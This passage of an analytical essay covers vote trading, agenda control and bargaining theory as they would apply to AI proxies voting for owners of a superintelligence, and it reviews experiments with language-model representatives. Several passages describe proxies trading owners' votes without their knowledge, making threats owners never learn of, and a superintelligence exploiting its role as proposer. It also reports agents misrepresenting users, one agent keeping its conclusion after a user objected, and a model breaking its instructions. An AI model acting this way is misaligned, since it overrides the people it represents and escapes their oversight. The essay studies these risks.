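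Complexity and distrust also prevented deals. Under unanimity, groups made 67 per cent of the predicted deals that covered two projects but only 23 per cent of those that covered three. Some participants promised a vote and then changed it at the last moment, after their partner had confirmed. In one game, two voters each had to support a project they disliked for the trade to work. One did so in 67 per cent of rounds and the other in 58 per cent, but both did so in only half the rounds. Proxies could overcome the complexity by calculation, and a system that enforced promises would remove much of the distrust.

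### Vote swapping by citizens

Ordinary citizens can trade votes too, as some tried to do in the 2000 US presidential election. Each state awards its electors separately, so Ralph Nader's supporters had a reason to switch to Al Gore only in closely contested "swing" states. A Gore supporter in a safe state could vote for Nader without changing who won there. Websites paired Nader supporters in swing states with Gore supporters in safe states, and each agreed to vote for the other's candidate. As the court opinion in *Porter v. Bowen* explains, the swap improved Gore's chances in the swing state without reducing Nader's share of the national vote. Nader's party needed more than 5 per cent of that vote to qualify for federal funding.

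These voters traded across places instead of issues, but each still gave up a vote that mattered less to them for one that mattered more. Because the ballots were secret, neither partner could check how the other voted.

Four days after the site Voteswap2000 opened, California's secretary of state, Bill Jones, threatened its owners with prosecution. They and the owners of a similar site immediately disabled their vote-swapping services. Government Technology reported that Jones called the practice "vote-buying", even though no money changed hands.

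The site owners sued, and in August 2007 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Jones had acted unconstitutionally. According to JURIST's *US appeals court rules California wrong to shut down 2000 vote-swapping websites* (2007), the court held that the First Amendment protected both the websites' swapping mechanisms and the swaps themselves, and rejected the state's argument that it needed to prevent corruption and fraud. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Petition for Rehearing En Banc* reports that the court declined to rehear the case in March 2008, though some judges dissented.

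Under the ruling, citizens may offer each other political support but may not sell it for private gain. There is good reason for this distinction, since everyone in a swap starts with the same number of votes and gives one up, whereas in a market the rich can buy more. Swaps aren't perfectly equal either, because an owner who cares about only one issue has many votes to spare, while an owner who cares about every issue has none.

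It is unclear how far the ruling would protect proxies. The legal commentary *First Amendment Right To Create Vote Swap Site* welcomed the ruling but stressed that speech offering an agreement is only sometimes protected. The people who swapped votes in 2000 had each chosen a particular exchange for political reasons they could explain. If two proxies trade votes without either owner knowing, a court might doubt that anyone has expressed an opinion.

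### What changes when proxies do the trading

At the start of a round, a Columbia committee with three issues had 60 possible exchanges of one vote for another. Most of the trades the students chose didn't benefit both partners. With 1,000 owners and 50 issues, there are about 1.2 billion possible exchanges, which is too many for any group of people to compare but not too many for a computer.

Proxies could also make deals that no pair would accept. In the next example, Dan and Eve join the other three owners, and three new bills come up for a vote.

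| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill 1 | +5 | −2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bill 2 | +1 | +5 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Bill 3 | −2 | +1 | +5 | −1 | −1 |

Each bill fails by three votes to two. Ana needs Ben's vote on bill 1, but she already supports bill 2, the one he cares about. She can only offer her vote on bill 3, which is worth 1 to him, while he would lose 2 by supporting bill 1. The other pairs have the same problem. A three-way trade solves it. Ben votes for bill 1, Carla for bill 2 and Ana for bill 3. All the bills pass, and Ana, Ben and Carla gain 4 each, while Dan and Eve lose 3 each.

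In a large electorate, even a long chain of vote traders would usually be too short to change the result. If a measure is failing by 20,000 votes, 10,001 opponents have to switch for it to pass. Human voters could hardly arrange that without a party or a leader, but proxies might arrange it among thousands of owners who had never heard of each other.

The effect of many deals depends on what the typical deal does to outsiders. Suppose that n owners make D deals, each of which benefits m partners by g and costs every outsider c. If all owners take part equally often, each ends up with

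D × [m × g − (n − m) × c] / n.

For the six-bill paradox, n is 3, m is 2, g is 1 and c is 4, so the average owner loses two thirds of a point per deal, and each owner would lose about 667 points over a thousand deals. For trades like Ana and Ben's first one, g is 4 and c is 2, and each owner would gain 2,000 points over a thousand deals. Greater volume therefore multiplies benefits as well as harm, but a proxy working only for its owner accepts both kinds of deal.

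Charroin and Vanberg's simulations suggest which kind would dominate under majority rule. They generated 10,000 random sets of payoffs for each combination of voters and projects, with gains and losses equally likely, and let the same selfish algorithm make deals covering up to six projects. The next table gives average payoffs with 18 projects, as multiples of what voters get under unanimity rule when nobody trades.

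| | Majority, no trading | Majority, trading | Unanimity, no trading | Unanimity, trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters | 2 | 1.52 | 1 | 1.87 |
| Five voters | 6 | 2.98 | 1 | 4.84 |

Trading halved the benefits of majority rule for five voters. The damage grew with the number of projects. With three voters, trading reduced the majority payoff from 2 to 1.84 for three projects and to 1.52 for 18. Citizens commanding a superintelligence would face far more than 18 questions, but one vote changes the result much more often in a small simulated committee than it would among millions of voters.

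Trading votes improved results under unanimity, because anyone who stands to lose from a deal can veto it. But in a large electorate, a unanimity rule would block almost every project. Even with just twenty voters, each with a 50% chance of liking a project, all of them would like it only about one time in a million.

The simulations and both experiments also assumed that everyone could see what everyone else wanted. Real proxies would have to ask each other, and they would have reason to lie. If Ben secretly liked bill 1, his proxy could pretend that he opposed it and demand Ana's vote on bill 2 in exchange for support Ben would have given anyway. Other proxies might respond by keeping their owners' preferences secret, which would make good trades harder to find.

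Casella and Macé conclude from their survey that vote trading produces gains only under special assumptions, and they see more promise in systems that let voters shift their own votes between issues. Their conclusion covers human voters with limited time. Faster search would help proxies find good trades that people miss, but it would not reduce the harm to people outside the trade, which is the main reason trading fails.

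### Trading an owner's vote without asking

When Ana's proxy votes for bill 2, it uses her vote to support something she opposes. Casella and Palfrey report that many people consider vote trading slightly unethical in legislators, because a representative who votes against constituents' interests seems to violate a basic principle of democracy. The political scientist Arthur Bentley defended logrolling in 1908 as simply compromise in its practical form. He argued that legislatures had always worked that way and that groups that couldn't bargain there would end up fighting.

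His argument from necessity is weaker for proxies, because they can vote sincerely on every question and let the majority decide, and the system would keep working without trades. The argument from intensity still applies. Ana would rather win on bill 1 and lose on bill 2 than the reverse, and a proxy that refuses to trade denies her that outcome.

Suppose Ana has told her proxy to pursue her interests but has never mentioned trading. The proxy's makers could argue that her general instruction is enough to authorize trades. Trades would come up constantly, many offers would expire within minutes, and having to approve each one would bring back the work that proxies are supposed to remove. But Lavi's comparison with a hired lawyer supports the opposite view, since a lawyer may negotiate freely but normally needs the client's agreement before accepting a settlement.

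Another reason to ask is that the proxy's estimates may be wrong. A sincere vote depends only on which side Ana is on, but a trade also depends on how strongly she feels about both issues, which is harder to infer from emails and past votes. If her loss from bill 2 is actually 6 instead of 1, the trade leaves her with a net loss of 1. The same mistake would not have harmed her if the proxy had voted sincerely.

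Some objections are so firm that no gain on another issue can offset them. Ana might rarely think about capital punishment and still refuse to vote for it, whatever she was offered in return. A proxy that measured her interest by how often she mentioned the subject would be willing to trade that vote for a small concession elsewhere.

Ana's consent also doesn't determine whether the trade is fair to Carla. Defenders of the deal can say that Carla lost to a majority, as people often do in a democracy, since two of the three owners prefer passing both bills to passing neither. That defence fails in the five-voter example, where trading led to a result that three of the five voters liked less than the result without trading.

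Asking an owner to approve every trade would be impractical, and a general instruction to get good results makes the proxy guess too much. A reasonable minimum would be for the owner to opt in to trading after seeing an example in which the proxy votes against her view, and to name the subjects on which it may never vote against her view. She should be able to see afterwards which votes it gave away and what she got in return. If she has not opted in, the proxy should vote her view on each issue, even when it has found a trade that it expects her to like.

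## Bargaining over packages and results no citizen chose

A group can adopt a combination of measures that none of its members wanted, even if nobody bargains. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla vote separately on three measures. Ana wants only the first and second, Ben only the first and third, and Carla only the second and third. Each measure passes by two votes to one, so the group adopts all three.

If every measure matters equally to every owner, this is a decent compromise, because each owner wins two votes and loses one. But suppose each measure is worth 1 to each supporter and −3 to its opponent. Each owner then gains 2 and loses 3, for a total of −1, so all of them would have been better off if every measure had failed.

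Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, use the same three ballots and prove that the danger exists whenever the winning combination appears on nobody's ballot. Every voter then disagrees with at least one of the decisions, and might care more about it than about all the others together. If they all do, they would all prefer to reverse every decision.

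The danger disappears with two measures and an odd number of voters, as long as nobody's view of one measure depends on the other. The two majorities must then share at least one member, who gets everything they voted for. The danger also disappears if each voter cares equally about every measure. Separate majority votes then produce the package with the fewest disagreements, counted across all voters and measures, so no other package can be better for everyone.

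### The paradox in real elections

Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) named the problem in *The paradox of multiple elections*. In the full form of the paradox, the winning combination gets fewer votes than any other, or ties for the fewest. They found a case in Los Angeles County, California, where people voted on 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. In the county, 11 of the propositions got more yes votes than no votes. None of the roughly 1.8 million ballots matched the county's result on all 28.

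Brams and colleagues weren't surprised, because 28 yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million combinations. Three propositions on environmental bonds make a better test, since they allow only eight. The county's voters approved the first and third and rejected the second. Fewer than 6 per cent of them voted that way, making the winning combination the fifth most common of the eight. Another 26 per cent voted for all three bonds, and 25 per cent voted against all three.

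Legislators produce similar results. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Only 18 per cent of members voted for both, while 36 per cent voted for just the trade agreement and 32 per cent for just the budget.

These figures don't show that voters disliked the results, because a ballot on separate questions records only each voter's favourite combination. As Brams and colleagues stress, most voters might still prefer the winning combination to the ones that got more votes. If the owners of a superintelligence voted on 50 measures, there would be more than a quadrillion combinations, and almost any result would be one nobody had voted for.

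### Measures that affect each other

Separate votes cause more trouble when a voter's opinion of one measure depends on what happens to another. *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains* (Lang and Xia, 2009) gives the example of five residents deciding whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court. Two want only the pool, two want only the court, and the fifth wants both. The first four would accept either facility alone but rank building both last.

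If everyone votes for their favourite combination, the pool and the court each pass by three votes to two. Four of the five residents get their last choice, even though there are only two measures and an odd number of voters.

Voting on the measures one after another would help. Once the pool had passed, the first four residents would all vote against the court. *A problem with referendums* finds that voting in sequence and vote trading both prevent a group from choosing a result that everyone ranks last. So trading can prevent some of the harm that separate votes cause, even though it also tends to leave everyone worse off. But the result of voting in sequence depends on the order. If the residents voted on the court first, they would get the court and no pool.

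A group could instead vote on whole packages. Brams and colleagues suggest letting people approve as many packages as they like, or rank them under the Borda count. Lang and Xia object that ranking every package becomes impossible once there are more than a few measures. If people name only their favourite package, each package might get only one vote. Someone could draw up a shortlist, but that person would then decide what the others can choose from.

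Proxies could avoid part of this difficulty. A proxy doesn't need a list of a quadrillion packages if it can work out how much its owner would like any package another proxy suggests. It could then look for changes that help its owner and that others might accept. But it would have to know how strongly its owner feels about each measure and how the measures affect each other, and few owners will have told it this.

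### Why a majority may never settle

Suppose the proxies of Ana, Ben and Carla have all this information and calculate that three separate votes would leave each owner at −1, so they agree to reject everything. Their agreement won't last if a majority can replace one package with another. Each package in the next table beats the one above it.

| Package | Ana | Ben | Carla | Who prefers it to the package above |
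|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three measures | −1 | −1 | −1 | – |
| No measures | 0 | 0 | 0 | All three |
| First measure only | +1 | +1 | −3 | Ana and Ben |
| First and second | +2 | −2 | −2 | Ana and Carla |
| All three measures | −1 | −1 | −1 | Ben and Carla |

After four votes, the owners are back at the package they all wanted to replace. By negotiating over packages they found a better result, but they had no way to keep it under majority rule.

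The same thing happens when a group divides something valuable. Suppose the three owners have to share 100 hours of a superintelligence's time. If Ana and Ben agree to take 50 hours each and leave Carla with none, Carla can offer Ben 60 hours and keep 40. Ana can then offer Carla 45 and keep 55. Ben can win Ana back by offering her 60 and keeping 40, and so on.

| Ana | Ben | Carla | Who prefers it to the division above |
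|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | – |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | Ben and Carla |
| 55 | 0 | 45 | Ana and Carla |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | Ana and Ben |

No division of the hours is stable. If every owner has some, two of them can take the third owner's hours and share them, and an owner who has none can offer one of the others a better deal. Faster proxies would repeat this cycle more quickly without ending it.

### The power to set the agenda

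McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when options vary along several dimensions, such as spending on medicine and spending on energy, such cycles include nearly every option except under extremely restrictive conditions. A chain of majority votes can then lead from almost any option to almost any other, even to one that everyone likes less than the starting point, as happens between the second and last rows of the table of measures.

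Whoever decides what the group votes on, and in what order, can exploit this. Suppose 100 hours are split 34 for Ana, 33 for Ben and 33 for Carla, and Carla's proxy controls the agenda. It first proposes 50 hours for Ana, none for Ben and 50 for Carla, which passes with Ana's and Carla's votes. It then proposes none for Ana, one for Ben and 99 for Carla. This passes too, because Ben prefers one hour to none and votes with Carla. Carla has tripled her share through two fair majority votes.

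*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains why real agenda setters are less powerful. The setter has to know everyone's preferences, and the voters have to vote sincerely at every step. If Ana had known about the second proposal, she would have voted against the first. The original split would then have won by two votes to one against the proposal to give Carla 99 hours.

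The order of voting can protect the group as well. British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the existing policy in the last vote, so a proposal must beat it directly to replace it. Feld and colleagues also show that it is easy to move a group towards the centre of opinion, but moving it far away usually takes an impractically long agenda or proposals that swing from one extreme to another.

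Proxies would weaken some of these limits. They wouldn't tire of an agenda with 10,000 steps, and they would notice differences between proposals too small for a person to care about. A company that stored the preferences of most owners would also have the information a setter needs. But if the setter had to publish the whole agenda before voting began, proxies could look further ahead than most legislators. When a setter reveals one proposal at a time, voters can't foresee what will follow and can do little but vote sincerely.

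### What a proposer can keep

Counter-offers can go on forever only if delay does no harm. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models bargaining in which delay reduces the value of the benefits being divided. In the simplest version, three members divide one unit of benefits. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and the group votes on it without amendments. If a majority accepts, the bargaining ends. Otherwise there is another draw, and the benefits are worth only a fraction d of what they were. When d, called the discount factor, is close to 1, waiting reduces their value only slightly.

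The proposer needs one more vote. A member who rejects the offer enters a new round with the same chances as everyone else, so that round is worth one third on average. Because of the delay, it is worth only d/3 now. The proposer therefore offers d/3 to one member and nothing to the other, and keeps

1 − d/3.

If d is 0.9 and the benefits are 100 hours, the proposer keeps 70 hours, the partner gets 30 and the third member gets none. The partner accepts because holding out is worth no more.

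With n members, where n is odd, the proposer has to pay d/n to half of the others and keeps

1 − d(n − 1)/2n.

In a large group, the proposer gets far more than any other member. With 1,000,001 owners and the same d, the proposer would keep about 55 of the 100 hours. Each of the 500,000 partners would get about a third of a second, and the other 500,000 owners would get nothing. Proxies that exchange offers in milliseconds would lose almost nothing by waiting, so d would be close to 1. Even then, the proposer would keep two thirds of the benefits in a group of three and about half in a very large group.

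People in laboratory experiments behave roughly as the model predicts. *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021) analysed data from all the experiments through 2018 on the majority version of the model. Most groups agreed without delay. The most common coalition was the smallest that could win, and proposers demanded more for themselves than they offered others. Experience and communication brought the results closer to the theory, and proxies would have plenty of both.

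After a proposal failed, participants tended to punish the person who made it and those who had supported it, which may discourage proposers from asking for too much. The model excludes such punishment by assuming that members act the same way in the same situation, whatever happened earlier. Without that assumption, Baron and Ferejohn show that almost any division can be stable among five or more patient members, because they can punish anyone who departs from it. Human legislators come and go and may not know how others acted in the past, but proxies could keep a complete record. Their bargaining might therefore settle on an equal division, or on a very unequal one that no proxy challenges because the others would punish it.

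Allowing amendments also helps the members whom a proposer would leave out. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) ran an experiment comparing bargaining with and without amendments. Amendments led to more equal shares but longer delays, and the proposer still got more than the partners. Delays would matter less to proxies than to people, so allowing amendments looks worthwhile for proxies.

### Who the proposer would be

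Millions of proxies could suggest packages at once, but they can vote on only a few. Whoever chooses those few has the same power as a proposer. That could be the platform that sorts the suggestions, the company whose proxies send theirs first, or the superintelligence itself, if citizens asked it to draft workable packages. The superintelligence would be a particularly powerful proposer. If citizens could only accept its package or keep the existing policy, it could choose the one it preferred among the many packages that a majority would accept.

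Everyone in the model expects the same share before the proposer is drawn at random, so a random draw seems fairest. But with a million owners and 10,000 decisions, about 99 per cent of owners would never be the proposer and would have to rely on others choosing them as partners.

The draw also has to be unpredictable. Ali, Bernheim and Fan, in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, found that the first proposer can take everything if the members can rule out enough people as the next proposer one round ahead. In a group of three, suppose everyone knows that Ana proposes now and Ben will propose next. Carla can't hope for more in the next round than the share Ben would offer for her vote, so Ana can offer her that share, discounted for the delay. But if the next proposer is always known in advance, Ben's offer is low for the same reason, as is each later offer, and Carla's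 vote ends up worth nothing. A published rota would thus be worse for most owners than a lottery just before each proposal.

### Fallbacks and threats

When two parties both have to agree, neither can buy a majority and ignore the rest. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for this case. It depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the negotiation fails. If an agreement gives the parties x and y, and their fallbacks are a and b, Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises

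(x − a)(y − b).

Nash derived this formula from a few conditions. For instance, parties in identical positions should get the same, and no other possible agreement should make both parties better off.

Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing the 100 hours and get nothing if they don't agree. Each gets 50, and the product is 2,500. Now suppose Ben also wants a new bus route, worth 20 hours to him, and needs Ana's vote. Ana doesn't mind the route and would normally support it, but her proxy announces that she will vote against it unless Ben agrees to a division she likes. Ben's fallback drops from 0 to −20. The largest product is now 60 × (40 + 20), or 3,600, so Ana gets 60 hours and Ben gets 40.

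The bus route still goes ahead, and nobody has produced anything new. Ben has paid ten hours to avoid a harm that Ana's proxy invented. In general, Ana's share is

(100 + a − b)/2,

so her proxy gains by lowering b even at some cost to her own fallback. If voting down the route would cost Ana 5, she would still get 57.5 hours. Ben's proxy can make the same calculation. If both lower the other's fallback by 20, the division returns to 50 each, but now both owners lose 20 if the talks collapse.

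A threat works only if the other side believes it. Once talks have failed, Ana gains nothing by voting against a bus route that she doesn't mind, so Ben might doubt that she would. A proxy could be more convincing than a person, because its maker could program it to carry out every threat and let other proxies inspect the program. Owners may never learn that their proxies make such threats, which might horrify some of them.

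Even without threats, somebody has to decide what happens when talks fail. The AI might keep to its current work, stop work on the disputed subject, or follow the results of separate majority votes. Each choice gives more bargaining power to the owners it suits. If the AI spends most of its time on medicine and would keep doing so without a deal, the owners who want more energy research will have to offer a lot for a small change.

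### Gridlock under unanimity

If every owner had to agree to a package, no owner could end up worse off than at the disagreement point, at least by their own proxy's estimate. Ana, Ben and Carla could agree to reject all three measures, which they all prefer to passing them all, and Ana and Ben could not impose the first measure on Carla. The allocation of the 100 hours would not keep cycling either, because any owner who stood to lose from a change could refuse it.

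But each owner can also refuse in order to be paid. Suppose a new reactor would benefit each of 99 owners by 1 and harm the last owner by 20. The winners could pay the loser 20 and still have 79 left to share. If four of the winners pretend that they would lose 20 as well, the five claims add up to 100. The other 95 owners gain only 95 between them, so they can't pay, and the reactor fails although a deal could have left everyone better off. Proxies can compute a fair settlement quickly, but only from honest figures, and a veto gives owners a reason to claim false losses.

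A refusal also leaves the existing policy in place, so unanimity favours people who already like it. This can stop a dangerous proposal, but it can also preserve a dangerous policy. A group might require 60 or 75 per cent as a compromise between majority rule, which can let a coalition exploit those outside it, and unanimity, which can block almost everything. A higher threshold makes a proposer offer something to more owners and leave fewer out, but it also makes each holdout harder to replace.

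### Three ways in which nobody chose a result

The objection that no citizen chose a result is weak on its own if it means only that the result was nobody's first choice, because that is true of nearly every compromise. If each of the three measures in the earlier example is worth 1 to each supporter and takes only 1 from its opponent, passing all three leaves each owner with 1. Passing only the two that Ana wants gives her 2 and the others 0. Requiring the result to match somebody's first choice would give one person everything they wanted and leave the others with less than the compromise does.

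They might mean instead that the result is worse for everyone than another available result, as when three measures leave each owner at −1. This objection is strong because no owner has any reason to defend the result. But it can't justify demanding a system that never produces such results. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver proved that with three or more measures, no rule can always avoid them if it decides each measure separately by the same method and treats all voters alike. Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, reach a similarly negative conclusion about elections that fill the seats of an assembly one at a time.

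Owners can reasonably expect their proxies to search for a package that everyone prefers before the AI acts. If the proxies find several, they still have to bargain over which to adopt, and an owner may do better under one than another. But it would be absurd for the proxies to leave everyone at −1 because they can't agree on how to share an improvement.

People may also object that no owner authorised the result. Suppose the proxies of the medicine and energy supporters are deadlocked, and one suggests that the AI stop all its work on farming for ten years to free up time for both. No owner has asked for this or considered it, but every proxy calculates that its owner would gain, so they all agree. The package might be excellent, but the only evidence for that is the proxies' estimates. Those estimates left out the price of food, and the owners had no chance to notice.

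Human legislators also agree to things their voters never considered, but voters elect them partly to make such decisions and can replace them afterwards. An owner can give a proxy similar authority by authorising a range of results in advance, such as any division that leaves at least 30 hours for medicine. A ten-year halt to farming research falls outside that range, so the owners should have the chance to ratify or reject it, especially if it would be hard to reverse.

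Whether people authorised a result is a separate question from whether the result is good for them. When Ana, Ben and Carla vote on three measures in person, they authorise every ballot, yet all of them still lose. The farming package could leave every owner better off even if no one agreed to it.

Some of the most troubling results don't fall under any of the three complaints. When a proposer takes 70 hours, gives a partner 30 and leaves Carla with none, the proposer and the partner have both chosen the division, perhaps with their owners' full approval. No other division would be better for everyone, because any hours for Carla must come from one of the other two. Carla objects because they chose to benefit themselves by leaving her with nothing.

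## How AI representatives have bargained and voted in experiments

In experiments with language models, some agents wrote opinions that their owners wanted to reword, and others gave away more than they needed to in a trade. These results give some reason to doubt bargaining theory's assumptions that each proxy knows what its owner wants and tries to get as much of it as possible.

None of these experiments involved citizens commanding a superintelligence, millions of proxies or a binding public vote. Agents took part in group decisions for real users in only one of them, a public platform called Habermolt, and the decisions were not binding. Another experiment replayed discussions that real people had held earlier. In a third, people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated for them in an experimental market. The rest were simulations or laboratory games in which the agents had no owners.

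### Habermolt's agents

Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built Habermolt, a deliberation platform, during a research fellowship in 2026. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the platform had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

An agent interviews each new user and saves what it learns in a text file, which serves as its memory. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it thinks it knows the user's views well enough. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences on the user's behalf, under instructions not to hedge or present both sides. The user may not know about this at the time. Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them about the topic.

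The agent's questions can affect the answers it gets. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a parent whose agent asks about banning social media for under-15s. The parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

Every agent can read all the opinions in a deliberation and propose a consensus statement. The agents then rank the statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner. Suppose nine agents rank three statements like this:

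| Ranking | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| B, C, A | 3 |
| C, A, B | 2 |

A beats B by six to three, B beats C by seven to two, and C beats A by five to four, so there is no Condorcet winner. The Schulze method compares chains of victories, and a chain's strength is the number of winning votes in its weakest link. A's chain to C through B has a strength of 6, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5. B's chain to A through C also has a strength of 5, while A's direct victory over B has a strength of 6, so A wins.

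New statements can arrive at any time. The platform places each one in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider, and then recalculates the winner. Agents don't send each other messages or make offers, so Habermolt tests representation and voting but not vote trading.

Low and Duys acknowledge that users could manipulate the system by sending in several agents or by pushing their agent towards a more extreme position. In the example, someone who favours B could add two agents that rank B, C, A. B's chain to A would then have a strength of 7, compared with 6 for A's victory over B, so B would win. No voting rule can prevent this kind of cheating if the platform can't tell how many people are behind the agents.

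### Agreement on vague statements

Because the agents both write the statements and vote on them, an agent might write to win instead of looking for common ground. Low and colleagues therefore compared the platform's process with nine other ways of producing a statement, using the same opinions from ten deliberations. The simplest, which served as the baseline, was to have one AI model read all the opinions and write a statement.

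Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the methods. For each agent, a judge read the user's profile and opinion and decided whether the method's statement or the baseline's represented the user better. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and counted only consistent verdicts. The judges also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for something close to a finished law. The table shows five of the ten methods, with GPT's score before Claude's.

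| Method | Preferred to the baseline | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank, Schulze method | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| Same rankings, different counting method | 57%, 88% | 2.3, 1.6 |
| One AI writes, with instructions to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |
| One AI writes (baseline) | 50%, 50% | 1.8, 1.4 |
| One AI writes 15 statements, agents rank them | 24%, 36% | 2.3, 1.8 |

Both judges found the agents' own process the most representative of the ten. Taking authorship away from the agents made the results worse, even though it should have removed the conflict of interest. But the winning statements were vague, even though the agents had instructions to rank vague statements low. Habermolt's winners averaged about 2 or less on the judges' scale, where "AI systems should be transparent and accountable" is an example of a 2.

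Low and colleagues explain the result as a trade-off. A statement that everyone can accept has to stay close to what they already share, and naming an institution and a deadline will lose some of them. The explanation is plausible, but the two judges disagreed about the best evidence for it. GPT chose the deliberately specific statement over the baseline for only 26 per cent of agents, while Claude chose it for 87 per cent. Nobody asked the users which statement they would have chosen.

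Vagueness would matter a great deal if the statement were an order to a superintelligence. An AI told only to be transparent and accountable would have to decide for itself what to disclose, to whom and when. The owners were most likely to disagree on those questions.

### Owners who don't check

Habermolt's users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and the platform immediately recalculates the result. It also emails each user weekly about the recent action by their agent that an AI judge considers most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through a platform-hosted agent, only 8 had ever revised one.

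Satisfied users would have no reason to revise anything, so this figure alone doesn't show how often agents were wrong. Among the few users who made corrections, some toned down absolute claims, for instance by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. Others added a position that the agent had left out, and one complained of not understanding the opinion at all. Another objected to an argument for world government by pointing out that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent's new version conceded the historical point but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up.

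Correcting the agent's memory changes only what it writes from then on. If it has already made the same mistake in thirty deliberations, the user has to find and fix all thirty opinions. The platform also can't tell whether a user is correcting a mistake or has changed their mind.

Low and Duys suspect that people don't check because the deliberations have no consequences. Binding votes might make owners more attentive, but few of Vanguard's small investors chose a voting policy even with money at stake. A system of proxies should probably not rely on owners to catch most errors, especially if each proxy votes hundreds of times a month.

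### Would the person have got the same result?

Another way to check a proxy is to compare what happens when it takes part with what happens when its owner does. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that a representative doesn't have to use its owner's words as long as the group's decision is equally good for the owner. If g(ω) is how much the owner likes a decision ω, the test looks at the gap

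| E[g(ω) when the person takes part] − E[g(ω) when the model takes part] |,

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. A good representative keeps this gap small under every decision procedure it might face.

Jarrett and colleagues tested this with records of 1,662 online discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. In each discussion, three to five people wrote opinions on a political question, and an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement. The participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models on some of these critiques, then had the models write critiques on behalf of people whose discussions had been left out of the training data.

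One participant, for example, accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model's critique only agreed with the draft and praised its nuance, while the larger model's critique repeated the warning. The researchers then gave the mediator the models' critiques in place of the real ones. Participants would have liked the resulting statements noticeably less when the critiques came from untrained models, but little or no less when they came from trained models.

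Another AI model predicted what the participants "would have liked", since nobody showed them the new statements. The participants had also written the opinions themselves, so the models took over only one step. Chen and colleagues cite a version of the work from a 2023 workshop, so it is older than its date suggests, and much stronger models now exist. Jarrett and colleagues want to use such models to simulate discussions, not to replace people in real decisions.

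Their test can also be too easy to pass in a large group. In a vote among a million people, a proxy could vote against its owner every time and still show almost no gap. The discussion groups were small enough for one person's critique to matter, and replacing it with an untrained model's lowered that person's predicted approval of the final statement. But when a second AI model compared the new statements with the originals, it detected little difference between trained and untrained models that replaced only one person, apparently because the mediator ignores critiques that differ from the rest. The differences were larger when models replaced the whole group, so that test is more informative.

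A proxy can also fail the test by getting its owner a better result than she would have gotten herself. If Nadia had marked the garden in the courtyard vote, the result would have been a coin toss between the shed, which she rates 6, and the playground, which she rates 0, for an average of 3. A proxy that marks the shed gets her 6, and the difference of 3 counts as a failure of representation. The definition therefore suits an owner who wants a faithful copy better than one who wants a skilled negotiator.

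### Bargaining styles

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared negotiators in a three-player trading game. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players took three turns each, offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two could accept or refuse.

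The researchers had 216 people play two games each and paid them their gains from one of the games as a cash bonus. They then ran the same games with language models and with Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent estimates the other players' values, makes the offer with the highest expected profit and updates its estimates after each reply. The next table shows the results for games with three colours of chips.

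| Players | Share of possible gains achieved by the group | Proposer's average gain from an accepted trade | Chips offered for each chip requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

The last column also covers accepted trades only. People and GPT-4o did about equally well as groups but behaved very differently. People tended to offer roughly one chip for one chip, and many mentioned fairness when describing their strategy afterwards. GPT-4o made generous offers that other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. It also tended to commit its chips early, which left it unable to take better offers later. The Bayesian agents earned the most, even though the other players often rejected their greedy proposals.

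An agent that trades generously loses little if the others are generous too. Suppose Ana values blue chips at 20 cents each, Ben values them at 90, and both value green chips at 50. If Ana gives Ben one blue chip for one green, she gains 30 cents and he gains 40. If she gives him two blue chips for one green, she gains 10 cents and he gains $1.30. If the other agents trade this way too, Ana will get similar bargains from them. Against a tough negotiator, she would keep giving and get little back.

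The experiment didn't test that situation, because each group contained only one type of player. Qian and colleagues warn that aggressive opponents could exploit models that concede readily, and that people might bargain harder once they know they are facing one. Both models date from 2024, and the researchers gave them only simple instructions, so current models may well negotiate differently. Instructions didn't guarantee good behaviour, though. The prompt told the models never to propose a trade that would lose them money, but in the two-colour game Gemini lost about 30 cents on average on the trades it proposed and others accepted.

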